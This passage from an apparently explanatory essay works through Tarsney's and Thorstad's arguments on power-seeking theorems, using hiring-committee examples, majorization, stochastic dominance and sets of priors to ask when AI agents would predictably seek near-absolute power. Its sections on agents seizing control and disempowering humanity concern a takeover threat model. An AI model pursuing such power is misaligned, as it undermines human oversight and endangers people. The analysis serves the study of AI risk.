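Thorstad uses Dreamland, his network of idle states, to pose a dilemma based on this sensitivity. If defenders of the theorems accept that most agents would enter a large enough Dreamland, then offering agents one would easily remedy the danger. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland's states equally, Thorstad replies that this abandons the counting argument, because the same agent might have no more reason to avoid one shutdown state than to avoid many.

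The second answer allows more options than he acknowledges. We can merge states that differ only in ways no agent is likely to care about, then count the merged states. This is easy in the hiring examples, because the candidates are natural units to count and hardly anyone choosing between them cares which day the letter goes out. But deciding which differences to ignore already requires a judgement about what agents are likely to want.

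## Why do some pairs stay unranked?

Even if we settle on a list of outcomes and agree that every rearrangement of a goal is as likely as the goal itself, we can't rank every pair of positions. According to Tarsney's Proposition 5, no ranking that compares every pair can also predict which of two positions an agent is more likely to choose under every permutation-invariant prior that meets his conditions. Some pairs stay unranked because we don't know how many outcomes the agent likes, or how strongly.

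### Removing one candidate or boosting one

One pair of positions is enough for the proof, described here with three candidates for a job. In the *removal position*, the agent eliminates one candidate, and a coin toss decides between the other two. In the *boost position*, each candidate has one ticket in a draw, and the agent adds two more for a candidate of its choice. So the agent can give the candidates probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in any order from the removal position, and 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 in any order from the boost position. It can also choose among the orders at random.

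Suppose the agent would be equally happy with either of two candidates but doesn't want the third. In the removal position, it removes the third and scores 1. In the boost position, it can score at most 3/5 + 1/5, or 4/5. If the agent wants only one of the candidates, removal gives that candidate a 1/2 chance and boost gives it a 3/5 chance.

Both positions treat all three candidates alike, so only the number of good candidates matters. The three goals with two good candidates favour removal, and the three with one favour boost. Orbit majority can't rank the pair because it requires the same verdict in every orbit. Permuted inclusion can't rank it either, because relabelling the candidates leaves both feasible sets unchanged. Neither set contains the other, since removal never gives a candidate more than 1/2 and boost never gives one less than 1/5.

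Most goals lie between these two kinds. If the candidates are worth 1, x and 0, removal scores (1 + x)/2 and boost scores 3/5 + x/5, so removal is better exactly when x is above 1/3.

Two priors complete the proof. The first divides 99% of its weight equally among the three goals with two good candidates and spreads the other 1% evenly over all goals. It meets all of Tarsney's conditions, and an agent drawn from it chooses removal more than 99% of the time. The second gives the 99% to the goals with one good candidate instead, and an agent drawn from it chooses boost more than 99% of the time. A complete ranking must put removal first, put boost first, or rank them equally. Putting either one first predicts the wrong choice under one of these priors, and an equal ranking is wrong under both, because it implies that the agent is equally likely to choose either position. The error about rotations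 in the proofs of Propositions 3 and 4 doesn't arise here, because no relabelling changes either feasible set.

Orbit majority also failed to rank some of the committees with fixed lotteries, but those committees had equal averages in every orbit. Here the averages rank the pair differently from one orbit to the next, so averaging instead of counting doesn't help. Tarsney concludes that a definition of power that ignores how agents get their goals will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

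The same construction works for any larger number of outcomes. With ten candidates, removal gives each of the remaining nine a chance of 1/9, while boost gives one candidate 3/12 and the others 1/12 each. Boost is better for an agent that likes up to five candidates, the two tie if it likes six, and removal is better if it likes seven, eight or nine.

### What an average conceals

Any scalar index will rank the pair. If three values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best, middle and worst average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so removal scores 0.625 and boost scores 0.600. A reader can't tell from these scores that boost is better for a third of the goals drawn from this prior, or that another symmetric prior would reverse the order.

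The ranking of removal and boost can change even between ordinary priors. Suppose each candidate is good with probability q, independently of the others, and worthless otherwise. Removal has the higher average if q is above 1/3, and boost does if q is below 1/3. So to rank them, we need to know how often the agent finds a candidate acceptable, even if we assume that the values are independent.

Tarsney considers an index whose definition doesn't mention goals. It is the highest probability the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. This equals the average attainable value under the prior just described with q = 1/2, so using the index amounts to choosing that prior. It gives removal 0.6875 and boost 0.65, and it is no better than the uniform prior at predicting what an agent with a single favourite will do.

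The ranking also depends on the number of outcomes. Under independent uniform values, removal scores higher with three outcomes, the two positions tie at 0.6 with four, and boost scores higher with five or more. With ten, boost scores about 0.568 and removal about 0.545.

### Cumulative probabilities that cross

We can tell whether a pair like this will reverse without trying every goal. Suppose a position offers every arrangement of the probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃, and the agent values the outcomes at v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃. The agent does best by giving the largest probability to the best outcome, the second largest to the second best, and the smallest to the worst. Nathanson (2021) proves this in *The Muirhead-Rado inequality, 1 Vector majorization and the permutohedron* by swapping two probabilities at a time. Whenever a better outcome has a smaller probability than a worse one, swapping their probabilities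 raises the expected value by the difference between the two outcomes' values times the difference between their probabilities.

The attainable value is therefore p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃. Because the probabilities add up to 1, we can rewrite it as

p₁(v₁ − v₂) + (p₁ + p₂)(v₂ − v₃) + v₃

For the two positions this gives:

- Removal: 0.5(v₁ − v₂) + 1.0(v₂ − v₃) + v₃
- Boost: 0.6(v₁ − v₂) + 0.8(v₂ − v₃) + v₃

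The numbers in front of the brackets are cumulative probabilities, added up from the largest. The gaps in the brackets are never negative, so if one position's cumulative probabilities are never lower than the other's, that position does at least as well for every goal. If each position has the higher cumulative probability at some step, each is better for some goals. Here boost is higher at the first step (0.6 against 0.5), so it is better when the only gap in value is between the best candidate and the rest. Removal is higher at the second step (1.0 against 0.8), so it is better when the only gap is between the worst candidate and the rest.

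One list of numbers *majorizes* another if the two have the same total and, when both are sorted from largest to smallest, the running totals of the first are never lower than those of the second. Nathanson's *The Muirhead-Rado inequality, 2* (2022) proves two classic theorems about this relation. G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya showed that one list majorizes another exactly when some *doubly stochastic* matrix turns the first into the second. Such a matrix is a square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Richard Rado showed that one list majorizes another exactly when the second is a weighted average of rearrangements of the first. The paper derives Rado's theorem from the earlier one in a few lines, using the fact that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of matrices that only rearrange a list.

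An agent can use those weights to imitate another position. Suppose a committee always gives Ann 50%, Ben 30% and Cal 20%. The cumulative probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, which never exceed the boost position's 0.6 and 0.8, so an agent in the boost position can produce the same lottery. It does this by boosting Ann with probability 3/4 and Ben with probability 1/4.

For positions that offer every arrangement of a single lottery, majorization is the same as inclusion. Orbit majority can't rank any further pairs, because the comparison between two such positions comes out the same for every goal in an orbit. Swapping labels doesn't help here as it did with positions that favoured different outcomes, because these positions don't favour any outcome.

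We can also see the crossing in the triangle of lotteries. The removal position's feasible set is an upside-down triangle with its corners at the midpoints of the large triangle's edges. The boost position's set is a smaller triangle that points the same way as the large one. Together they make a six-pointed star, with each set's three corners lying outside the other set.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

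Tarsney attributes the reversal to different agents wanting different kinds of power. An agent that is easy to please thinks most outcomes are nearly as good as possible, so it mainly wants protection from the few bad ones. A hard-to-please agent wants to raise the chances of the few good outcomes, because it thinks most of the others are nearly as bad as possible.

Tarsney also describes an agent that places half the outcomes near the top of its scale of value and half near the bottom. It mainly wants an outcome from the upper half and doesn't much care which. Four candidates are enough to show how this differs from the other cases. We can add a *shortlist position*, from which the agent picks two candidates. Those two get a 40% chance each, and the other two get 10% each.

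| Candidates the agent likes, out of four | Removal | Shortlist | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Average with independent uniform values | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Each position is best for one kind of agent, and no two of the three are comparable. Under the uniform prior, the shortlist ranks first and the other two tie.

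An observer who claims to know nothing about the agent might add another symmetry, that a goal is as likely as its reverse, in which good and bad swap. With three candidates, this is enough to rank removal above boost. Reversing a goal turns x into 1 − x, and at least one of these is always above 1/3, so at least as many agents prefer removal. The average for removal is also higher.

With four candidates, the extra symmetry isn't enough to rank the two positions. An agent equally likely to like one candidate or three averages 0.67 from the removal position and 0.65 from the shortlist position. An agent that likes exactly two scores 0.67 and 0.80, respectively. Both cases satisfy the new symmetry but give opposite rankings. To choose between them, we need some idea of how often agents have each kind of goal, which the cautious approach was meant to avoid.

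### How often do random lotteries cross?

Suppose two positions each offer every arrangement of one lottery, with the two lotteries drawn independently and uniformly from all possible lotteries. With two outcomes, one lottery always majorizes the other, but with three, the chance of this is 3/4.

For larger numbers of outcomes, we can use a result from quantum physics, where majorization determines which states an experimenter can convert into which others. In *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence*, Cunden, Facchi and colleagues (2020) prove that the chance that majorization ranks a random pair falls to zero as the number of outcomes, n, grows. They also simulated a million random pairs at each of several sizes, up to 1,024 outcomes. The chance fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.41, so having ten times as many outcomes cuts it by about 60%.

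Simulations suggest that the chance falls much faster than has been proved. Jain, Kwan and Michelen (2024) show in *Entangled states are typically incomparable* that it is at most a constant times (n/log n)^(−1/16). This guarantees a power-law decline, but a very slow one, since n/log n has to grow 65,536-fold to halve the bound. They presume that the chance actually falls faster. It falls because majorization requires the same lottery to have the higher cumulative probability at every step, while at any single step either lottery is equally likely to have it. When two steps are far apart, knowing which lottery leads at one tells us little about which leads at the other.

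This chance still falls much more slowly than the chance of inclusion between random lists of certain outcomes, which shrinks exponentially. An agent with much more influence will also often lead at every step. For example, the strong committee's cumulative probabilities, 0.8 and 0.9, both exceed the weak committee's 0.5 and 0.75. Crossings are more likely between positions that give the agent similar amounts of influence in different forms.

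### Does near-absolute power escape the problem?

Tarsney allows one important exception, for absolute power. Its cumulative probabilities are 1 from the first step, so no other position's probabilities can exceed them. He argues that nearly absolute power must be nearly as attractive, and that his results will therefore be more predictive if future AI agents have a good chance of gaining it.

How strongly absolute power attracts an agent depends on what the agent already has. Suppose an agent can keep its present position or try for absolute power, and if it fails, its least favourite candidate gets the job. From the boost position, an agent with a single favourite accepts any risk of failure below 40%, and an agent that likes two candidates accepts any risk below 20%. Agents with goals in between have thresholds between 20% and 40%, so we can predict that any agent that prefers some candidates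 to others will take a 19% risk. The prediction holds even if success brings only the power to give any one candidate a 98% chance, with 1% for each of the others.

We can't make that prediction from the removal position. An agent with a single favourite would accept a risk of almost 50%, but an agent that likes two candidates can already get everything it wants and would accept no risk. This fits a condition Tarsney states for his stricter relations, interiority and permuted interiority. These relations rank absolute power above another position only if the agent can't guarantee any event from that position, such as "someone other than Cal gets the job".

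Near-absolute power also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. With a 98% chance for one candidate and 1% for each of the others, the cumulative probabilities are 0.98 and 0.99. Those for the removal position are 0.5 and 1, so the two sets still cross. This hardly matters under independent uniform values, because removal is better only if x is above about 0.98, which is true of 2% of goals. But under the earlier prior, which puts 99% of its weight on goals with two good candidates, the agent chooses removal about 99% of the time.

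This is a problem for part of Tarsney's argument, where he says that the probability of choosing a position changes continuously with the lotteries it offers, as expected utility does. Expected utility does change continuously, but the probability of choice can jump when many agents are exactly indifferent. If the alternative to removal is truly absolute power, agents with two good candidates toss a coin, and about half of all agents choose power. If the power falls short of absolute by any amount, however small, all of those agents choose removal, and the share choosing power drops to about 1%.

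In this example, an agent never loses more than 0.01 by choosing near-absolute power over removal, but most agents may still not choose it. If the removal position were worse for the agent by slightly more than 0.01, every agent would choose near-absolute power. The prediction that agents will choose such power is therefore useful when the alternatives are clearly worse, but fragile when some alternative already gives the agent nearly all it wants. Tarsney makes a similar qualification, and adds that instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little about future AI agents if they live in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power and seeking power is risky.

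Thorstad doubts that we can infer how far agents will go to get power from how useful it is. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

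Tarsney's model can represent such scruples if outcomes include how the agent reached them. But then an agent that seizes control can't bring about any outcome in which it never seized control. Seizing control therefore doesn't lead to near-absolute power in Tarsney's sense, and the exception doesn't cover agents that care about the means. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible if we divide outcomes finely enough.

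Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to seeking power. He replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to be averse to power-seeking than attracted to it. This is reasonable when we really know nothing about the agent, but less so when its designers tried to make it averse.

An agent can have absolute power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza together, where everyone would go along with anyone else's suggestion. Each person has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. He suggests that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

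## Can stochastic dominance rank more pairs?

A scalar index such as POWER depends on both a prior over goals and a rule for combining attainable values. POWER takes a plain average, so a gain from 0.1 to 0.2 for one goal counts as much as a gain from 0.8 to 0.9 for an equally likely goal. We could instead average the square roots, which gives more weight to gains for goals with low attainable values, or count the goals for which the agent attains at least 0.9. *First-order stochastic dominance* ranks one position above another only when it scores at least as high under every rule that rewards higher attainable values. We still need a prior, but we don't have to choose a rule.

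### Two tickets and a coin

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, explains stochastic dominance with a fair coin and two tickets. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. Neither ticket is better in every case, since each wins on a different side of the coin. But both give a 1/2 chance of at least $1, and only the Tails ticket gives any chance of $2. The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket because, for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some amounts it is more likely to.

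*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) uses an equivalent definition, in which one gamble dominates another if every increasing function of the payoff has at least as high an average under the first gamble as under the second. So when one gamble dominates another, we can rank them without choosing a rule.

To compare positions, we draw a goal from the prior and treat the value attainable from each position for that goal as its payoff. One position dominates another if, for every value threshold, the agent is at least as likely to reach it from the first position as from the second.

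Tarsney notes that hardly any decision theorist defends choosing a stochastically dominated option. However good that option might turn out to be, the alternative is at least as likely to be that good. This argument doesn't apply to an agent choosing its own position, because the agent knows its goal. It is like someone who picks a ticket after seeing the coin land, and it may rightly take the Heads ticket. Dominance is better suited to someone who must choose a position for an agent before learning what the agent wants.

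### Permuted inclusion implies dominance

If one position's feasible set contains a relabelled copy of another's, the first position is at least as good at every threshold under every permutation-invariant prior. Let s be the position with the larger set, s′ the other, and R any goal. Let R* be the goal that values each outcome as R values its relabelled counterpart. Each lottery available from s′ then scores as much under R* as its copy scores under R. The copy is available from s, so

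V(s, R) ≥ V(s′, R*).

So for any threshold t, V(s, R) is at least as likely as V(s′, R*) to reach t. Because the prior treats all rearrangements alike, R* has the same distribution as R. We can therefore replace R* with R in this comparison, which completes the proof.

The proof applies the relabelling only once, so it works for rotations as well as swaps. Committees D and E differ by a rotation. D gives Ann, Ben and Cal fixed chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, while E gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. If the agent has a single favourite, equally likely to be any of the three, both committees give it a 50%, 30% or 20% chance of getting that candidate, each with probability 1/3. The two therefore tie at every threshold, although E is better for two of the three goals.

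If the agent again has a 1% chance of choosing the new employee itself on committee D, each of the three chances on D rises slightly, so D dominates E. But E is still better for the same two goals, and an observer who predicted the agent's choice from dominance would be wrong two times in three.

Dominance can also rank pairs that permuted inclusion leaves unranked. Suppose that on committee G the agent can have Ann for certain, Ben for certain, or a lottery that gives Ann 30%, Ben 30% and Cal 40%. On committee H it can have a lottery that gives Ann 40%, Ben 40% and Cal 20%, or one that gives Ann 20%, Ben 40% and Cal 40%. Every lottery on G gives Ann and Ben each at least three quarters of Cal's chance. To fit a copy of H inside G, the same candidate on H would therefore have to take Cal's place in both lotteries. Only Cal can do so in the first lottery and only Ann can in the second, so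 no relabelling works.

Suppose the candidates are worth 1, x and 0 in some order. On G, the agent attains 1 in four of the six arrangements and at least 0.4 + 0.3x in the other two. On H, it attains 0.4 + 0.4x in four and 0.4 + 0.2x in two. If we sort each committee's six values from highest to lowest, G's value is at least as high as H's at every rank, whatever x is. G therefore dominates H under every permutation-invariant prior, except one that assigns probability 1 to the agent being indifferent. H is still better for some goals. For example, an agent that values Cal at 1, Ben at 0.5 and Ann at 0 attains 0.6 on H and 0.55 on G.

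A ranking by dominance under every permutation-invariant prior is also transitive, unlike orbit majority. It doesn't require us to compare goals measured on different scales, because we can check it one orbit at a time, and all the goals in an orbit have the same list of values. With a single prior over many orbits, the ranking can depend on how we scale each goal.

### Each goal, each threshold, or the average

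Readers can easily confuse three comparisons, each of which implies the next but not the reverse:

| Comparison | What it requires | A pair that meets it but not the stricter comparison above |
|---|---|---|
| Better for each goal | The first position does at least as well whatever the agent wants | |
| Better at each threshold | The first position is at least as likely to reach any given attainable value | G over H |
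| Better on average | The first position has the higher mean attainable value | Removal over boost, if each candidate is good with probability 1/2 |

Of the three comparisons, only the one made goal by goal needs no prior. D and E show that none of the three is the same as being better for more goals.

The removal and boost positions from the running example show how much the prior matters. In the removal position the agent rules out one of three candidates, and in the boost position it makes one likelier. Under independent uniform values between 0 and 1, the chances of reaching various thresholds are:

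| Attainable value of at least | Removal | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.6 | 57.6% | 55.0% |
| 0.7 | 37.8% | 30.6% |
| 0.8 | 19.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.9 | 5.4% | 1.3% |

Removal is ahead at every threshold between 0 and 1, including those not in the table. So under this prior, removal ranks higher whichever rule we use to combine the values, even though boost is better for a third of the goals.

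This dominance disappears if we add a fourth candidate, because the two averages are then equal and neither position can strictly dominate the other. With five or more candidates, boost has the higher average, but removal is still more likely to reach a value very close to 1, because it only requires that all but one of the candidates be excellent.

Even with three candidates, boost dominates if the agent always has a single favourite, and removal dominates if it always likes two. So neither dominates the other under every permutation-invariant prior.

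### Allowing a small violation

One option fails to dominate another if it is even slightly less likely to reach just one threshold. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, imagine a choice between one dollar for certain and a 99% chance of a million dollars. The gamble doesn't dominate, because it is less likely to pay at least one dollar. Someone who had no use for more than one dollar would prefer the certain dollar. Leshno and Levy call such preferences "extreme" and doubt that any investor has them.

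They propose *almost stochastic dominance*, which tolerates limited violations of dominance. To measure the violation, we line up each option's possible payoffs from worst to best and compare them at each rank. The *violation ratio* is the total of the gaps against the favoured option divided by the total of all gaps. In the example, the gamble is behind by one dollar in its worst 1% of cases and ahead by $999,999 in the other 99%, so its violation ratio is about one in a hundred million. An option almost dominates another if its violation ratio is no higher than a chosen tolerance ε, which must be below 1/2.

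Choosing a tolerance also determines which preferences to ignore. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) restates the original theorem. With tolerance ε, one option almost dominates another exactly when it has at least as high an expected utility for everyone whose marginal utility is never more than 1/ε − 1 times its lowest level. A tolerance of 5% therefore includes people for whom an extra dollar is worth up to 19 times as much at one level of wealth as at another, while a tolerance of one third lowers that limit to twice as much. As the tolerance approaches 1/2, the limit approaches 1, and only people who value every dollar equally remain.

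Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, relate the violation ratio to the average. It follows from their formulas that

violation ratio = ½ × (1 − difference in averages / average size of the gaps).

The ratio is below 1/2 only if the favoured option has the higher average, so a tolerance of 1/2 would rank every pair by its averages. A tolerance of zero gives strict dominance, and tolerances in between rank some of the pairs that strict dominance leaves out.

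When we apply this theorem to power, the "utility function" is the rule for combining attainable values across goals. It isn't the agent's own goal, which we have already used to calculate each attainable value.

Leshno and Levy also proposed a version for risk-averse people, for whom each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. Tzeng and colleagues showed that this part of the theorem is wrong by constructing two payoff distributions between 0 and 5, with averages of 2.75 and 2.5. At a tolerance of one fifth, the original rule ranks the first higher, but a person with one of the utility functions it was meant to cover would prefer the second. They repaired the definition by comparing running totals of the area under each cumulative distribution and requiring the favoured option to have at least as high an average. The theorem used here doesn't assume risk aversion, so it is unaffected.

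### Removal and boost with a tolerance

Suppose again that each of the three candidates is good (worth 1) with probability q, independently of the others, and otherwise worth 0. If q = 1/2, the eight possible goals are equally likely. Removal is behind by 0.1 for each of the three goals with one good candidate, ahead by 0.2 for each of the three with two, and tied for the other two. Its violation ratio is therefore 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third.

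For other values of q, the chance of exactly one good candidate is 3q(1 − q)² and the chance of exactly two is 3q²(1 − q). After cancelling, removal's violation ratio is

(1 − q)/(1 + q).

Boost's ratio is whatever remains, 2q/(1 + q).

| Chance that a candidate is good | Position with the higher average | Its violation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Boost | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | Boost | 18% |
| 1/3 | Neither | 50% for both |
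| 1/2 | Removal | 33% |
| 0.9 | Removal | 5.3% |

With a tolerance of 5%, removal ranks higher if q is above about 0.905, boost ranks higher if q is below about 0.026, and the pair is unranked otherwise. With a tolerance of one third, removal ranks higher if q is at least 1/2, and boost ranks higher if q is at most 0.2. So raising the tolerance ranks the pair under more priors, but the prior still determines which position ranks higher.

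We could also consider only rules with diminishing returns, such as averaging square roots. All of these rank boost above removal if q is at most 1/3, because removal's losses come at lower attainable values than its gains. If q is above 1/3, some rank boost higher and others rank removal higher.

A low tolerance can also leave out verdicts that most people would accept. On the strong committee, the agent can give any candidate an 80% chance and the others 10% each. The fixed committee always gives Ann 5%, Ben 50% and Cal 45%. Suppose the agent wants to keep one of the three out, and each is equally likely to be the unwanted one. On the strong committee, its best chance of success is 0.9 whichever candidate is unwanted. On the fixed committee, it is 0.95, 0.55 or 0.5. When each committee's values are sorted, the strong committee is behind by 0.05 at the highest and ahead by 0.35 and 0.4 at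 the other two, so the violation ratio is 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%. A tolerance of 5% therefore leaves the pair unranked.

### Who sets the tolerance?

Leshno and Levy say that the tolerance is "determined subjectively", but they also suggest an experiment to measure it. Researchers could offer people two gambles, neither of which dominates the other, and raise the top prize of one until 95% of people choose it. The violation ratio at that point would show how much violation people overlook. Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch (2010), in *Economically relevant preferences for all observed epsilon*, later used the choices of 400 subjects to define which preferences matter in practice.

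These experiments measure how people value money, not how much a benefit for one possible goal should compensate for a loss for another, so we can't simply apply their results to power. The preferences we would exclude are also less strange for power. Hardly anyone stops caring about money after the first dollar, but it is reasonable to ask for what share of goals an agent can attain at least 0.6. In the example with q = 1/2, the answer is 7/8 for boost and 1/2 for removal. With a tolerance of one third, we would ignore this question and rank removal higher.

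We can avoid choosing a tolerance by reporting the violation ratio. *Almost Dominance* (2023) proposes a coefficient that identifies every tolerance at which one distribution almost dominates another, and Baíllo and colleagues estimate the smallest such tolerance from samples. Estimating it this way would be useful in a large environment, where we can calculate attainable values only for a sample of goals. A sample can support the claim that the violation ratio is below 5%, but it can't establish strict dominance in general, because pairs that aren't ordered can be arbitrarily close to pairs that are.

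Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice when they compare models by the whole distribution of their scores. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) describes having to fix a threshold as a shortcoming of almost dominance, especially when ranking many models at once. It combines each model's violation ratios against all the others into one score, and ranks the model with the lowest score first. It uses a different measure of distance to calculate the ratios, so its figures aren't comparable with those above. The same method would give us a complete ranking of positions without a tolerance. But a position's score would depend on which other positions we included, so adding one could reverse the order of two others.

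Neither POWER nor Tarsney's definitions of power use stochastic dominance. The rankings by dominance and almost dominance in this section illustrate how these tools could apply.

### Can background noise settle the ranking?

Strict dominance needs no tolerance, and it can rank far more pairs of gambles when the same independent risk is added to both. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if one gamble has a higher average payoff than another, some such risk makes the first dominate the second. An added risk with a finite average can't make a gamble dominate another whose average payoff is the same or higher.

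For example, suppose a gamble pays $12 or costs $10 with equal probability. Playing doesn't dominate refusing, since the player might lose money. But the average gain is $1, and Pomatto and colleagues construct a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes playing dominate refusing. They consider risks of this size plausible for people who might lose their jobs or whose houses might fall in value.

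Adding noise helps because it makes the difference between the two gambles at any one threshold a weighted average of the original differences at many thresholds. If the noise is spread widely enough, the weights are nearly equal across the range where the gambles differ, so the gamble with the higher average comes out ahead. For this to hold at extreme thresholds too, the noise must in general be unbounded and have tails thick enough that very large values are not too rare, which rules out the normal distribution.

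Tarsney, who discovered the effect independently, uses it in *Exceeding Expectations* to defend stochastic dominance as a complete theory of rational choice. He considers agents that care about the total amount of value in the world and are very unsure about the background value, which is the amount that doesn't come from their own choices. If this uncertainty has thick enough tails and a large enough scale, dominance requires these agents to maximise expected value in most ordinary choices. Dominance requires them to accept a gamble on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff only if they are much more uncertain, so they may often decline such gambles. Tarsney assumes that the background value is independent of the agent's choice and adds to the value the choice produces.

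Mathematically, the result also applies to attainable values. In the example with q = 1/2, removal has the higher average, and adding noise from a two-sided exponential distribution makes removal dominate boost if the noise's standard deviation is at least about 0.71. Normal noise never makes removal dominate, however large the noise is, and neither does noise with a lowest possible value. Removal has a disadvantage at attainable values between 0.5 and 0.6 and an advantage between 0.8 and 1. At very low thresholds, thin-tailed noise gives far more weight to the disadvantage than to the advantage.

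It is harder to say what the noise would represent. Attainable values run from 0 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.71 would be much larger than most differences between positions. An agent that knows its goal would choose the same position with or without the noise, because adding an independent amount to both options doesn't change which has the higher expected utility.

The noise makes more sense for someone who chooses a position for one person and also cares about the total success of many others, which is then the background. But if each person's attainable value is at least 0, the others' total can't fall below 0, so removal still doesn't strictly dominate boost. The violation of dominance might be tiny, but we would need a tolerance to ignore it.

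When the noise produces dominance, it ranks positions by their averages under the prior we started with. Pomatto and colleagues show that a single source of noise can do this for any finite list of gambles with different averages, provided very large payoffs are rare enough. Bounded attainable values always meet this condition. If we change q from 1/2 to 0.2, boost has the higher average, and suitable noise makes boost dominate removal instead.

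## Can power be scored as a range over several priors?

Adding noise makes the position with the higher average dominant, but which average is higher still depends on the prior. An observer who can't decide between several reasonable priors can keep them all and calculate POWER under each. A position's score is then a range, from the lowest POWER that any prior in the set gives it to the highest. (The agent in these examples gets no reward before somebody is hired, so POWER is just its average attainable value.)

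### A committee of priors

Philosophers and statisticians study sets of priors under the name *imprecise probability*, which Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* did much to popularize. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that together represent one person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. For any bet, the members' expected payoffs range from a lowest to a highest value. For power, the unknown is the agent's goal, and the payoff is the value the agent can attain.

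The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people may use such sets because they have made "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, and not only because they are unclear about their own beliefs. The passage is reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

A single prior also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one observer has watched an agent assess a hundred candidates and approve about half, while another knows nothing about the agent and picks 1/2 because that treats approval and rejection alike. Both calculate the same POWER for every position. Even with single priors, the first observer's opinion will change less when new evidence arrives, but the POWER scores don't reflect this. If the observers used sets of priors instead, the first might consider probabilities from 0.4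 to 0.6, and the second a much wider range.

### Between one prior and all priors

If the set contains only one prior, the lowest and highest POWER are the same, so the range reduces to a scalar index. If the set contains every prior, one position ranks at least as high as another when its POWER is at least as high under all of them. This is equivalent to the goal-by-goal comparison, because for any goal the set includes a prior that is certain of it.

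Oberman takes this second extreme position. He requires a measure of power to use no prior over goals, partly because the person whose power he measures has one utility function, and partly because he considers the prior the known weak point of theorems about power-seeking.

A set can also consist of all the permutation-invariant priors. One position then ranks at least as high as another if its average is at least as high in every orbit. The fixed committees L, M and K, which orbit majority couldn't put in order, all tie under this ranking. Ranking by POWER under every prior in a set is transitive for any set, because the ranking under each prior is transitive.

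### When ranges overlap

Suppose again that each of the three candidates is good with probability q, independently of the others. Removal, which is 0.2 ahead of boost when two are good and 0.1 behind when one is, then has a lead in POWER of

3q(1 − q)(3q − 1)/10

The ranking therefore flips at q = 1/3.

| Chance that a candidate is good | Removal | Boost | Removal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.296 | 0.315 | −0.019 |
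| 1/3 | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.014 |
| 0.6 | 0.792 | 0.734 | 0.058 |

Both scores rise with q, so the lowest and highest values of q give the ends of each range. If q can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, removal ranges from 0.296 to 0.792 and boost from 0.315 to 0.734. Boost is higher when q is 0.2 and removal is higher when q is 0.6, so the pair is unranked.

If q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, removal ranges from 0.568 to 0.792 and boost from 0.554 to 0.734. Removal is ahead under every prior in the set, although these ranges overlap too. Somebody who saw only the ranges might conclude that boost could be ahead, because its highest score, 0.734, is above removal's lowest, 0.568. But those two scores come from different priors. Removal scores 0.568 only if q is 0.4, and boost then scores 0.554.

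The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar warning about a coin of unknown bias. The probabilities of heads and tails may each be anything from 0 to 1, but these ranges leave out that the two probabilities always add up to 1. To rank two positions, we should therefore calculate the range of the difference between their scores. Here removal leads by 0.014 to 0.058, so it ranks higher.

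Comparing separate ranges works even worse when the set contains every prior. If one possible goal values all outcomes at 0 and another values them all at 1, every position's range runs from 0 to 1. Comparing the committees under each prior still ranks the strong one above the weak one, because its POWER is always at least as high and usually higher.

Levi also argued that a credal set should include every weighted average of its members, since each average is a possible way to resolve the conflict between them. Adding these averages never changes how two positions rank. POWER under a half-and-half mixture of two priors is halfway between its values under each, so if removal scores higher under both priors, it also scores higher under the mixture.

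### Choosing a position when the priors disagree

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with a credal set. When the options are positions, the rules suit someone who must choose on the agent's behalf before learning its goal. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares most of the rules in this table. The last rule comes from work on decisions with uncertain rewards.

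| Rule | How it works | q from 0.2 to 0.6 | q from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | Drop an option if its highest average is below another's lowest | Keep both | Keep both |
| Maximality | Drop an option if another has a higher average under every prior | Keep both | Removal |
| E-admissibility | Keep an option if it has the highest average under at least one prior | Keep both | Removal |
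| Worst case | Choose the option whose lowest average is highest | Boost | Removal |
| Minimax regret | Choose the option whose largest shortfall from the best option is smallest | Removal | Removal |

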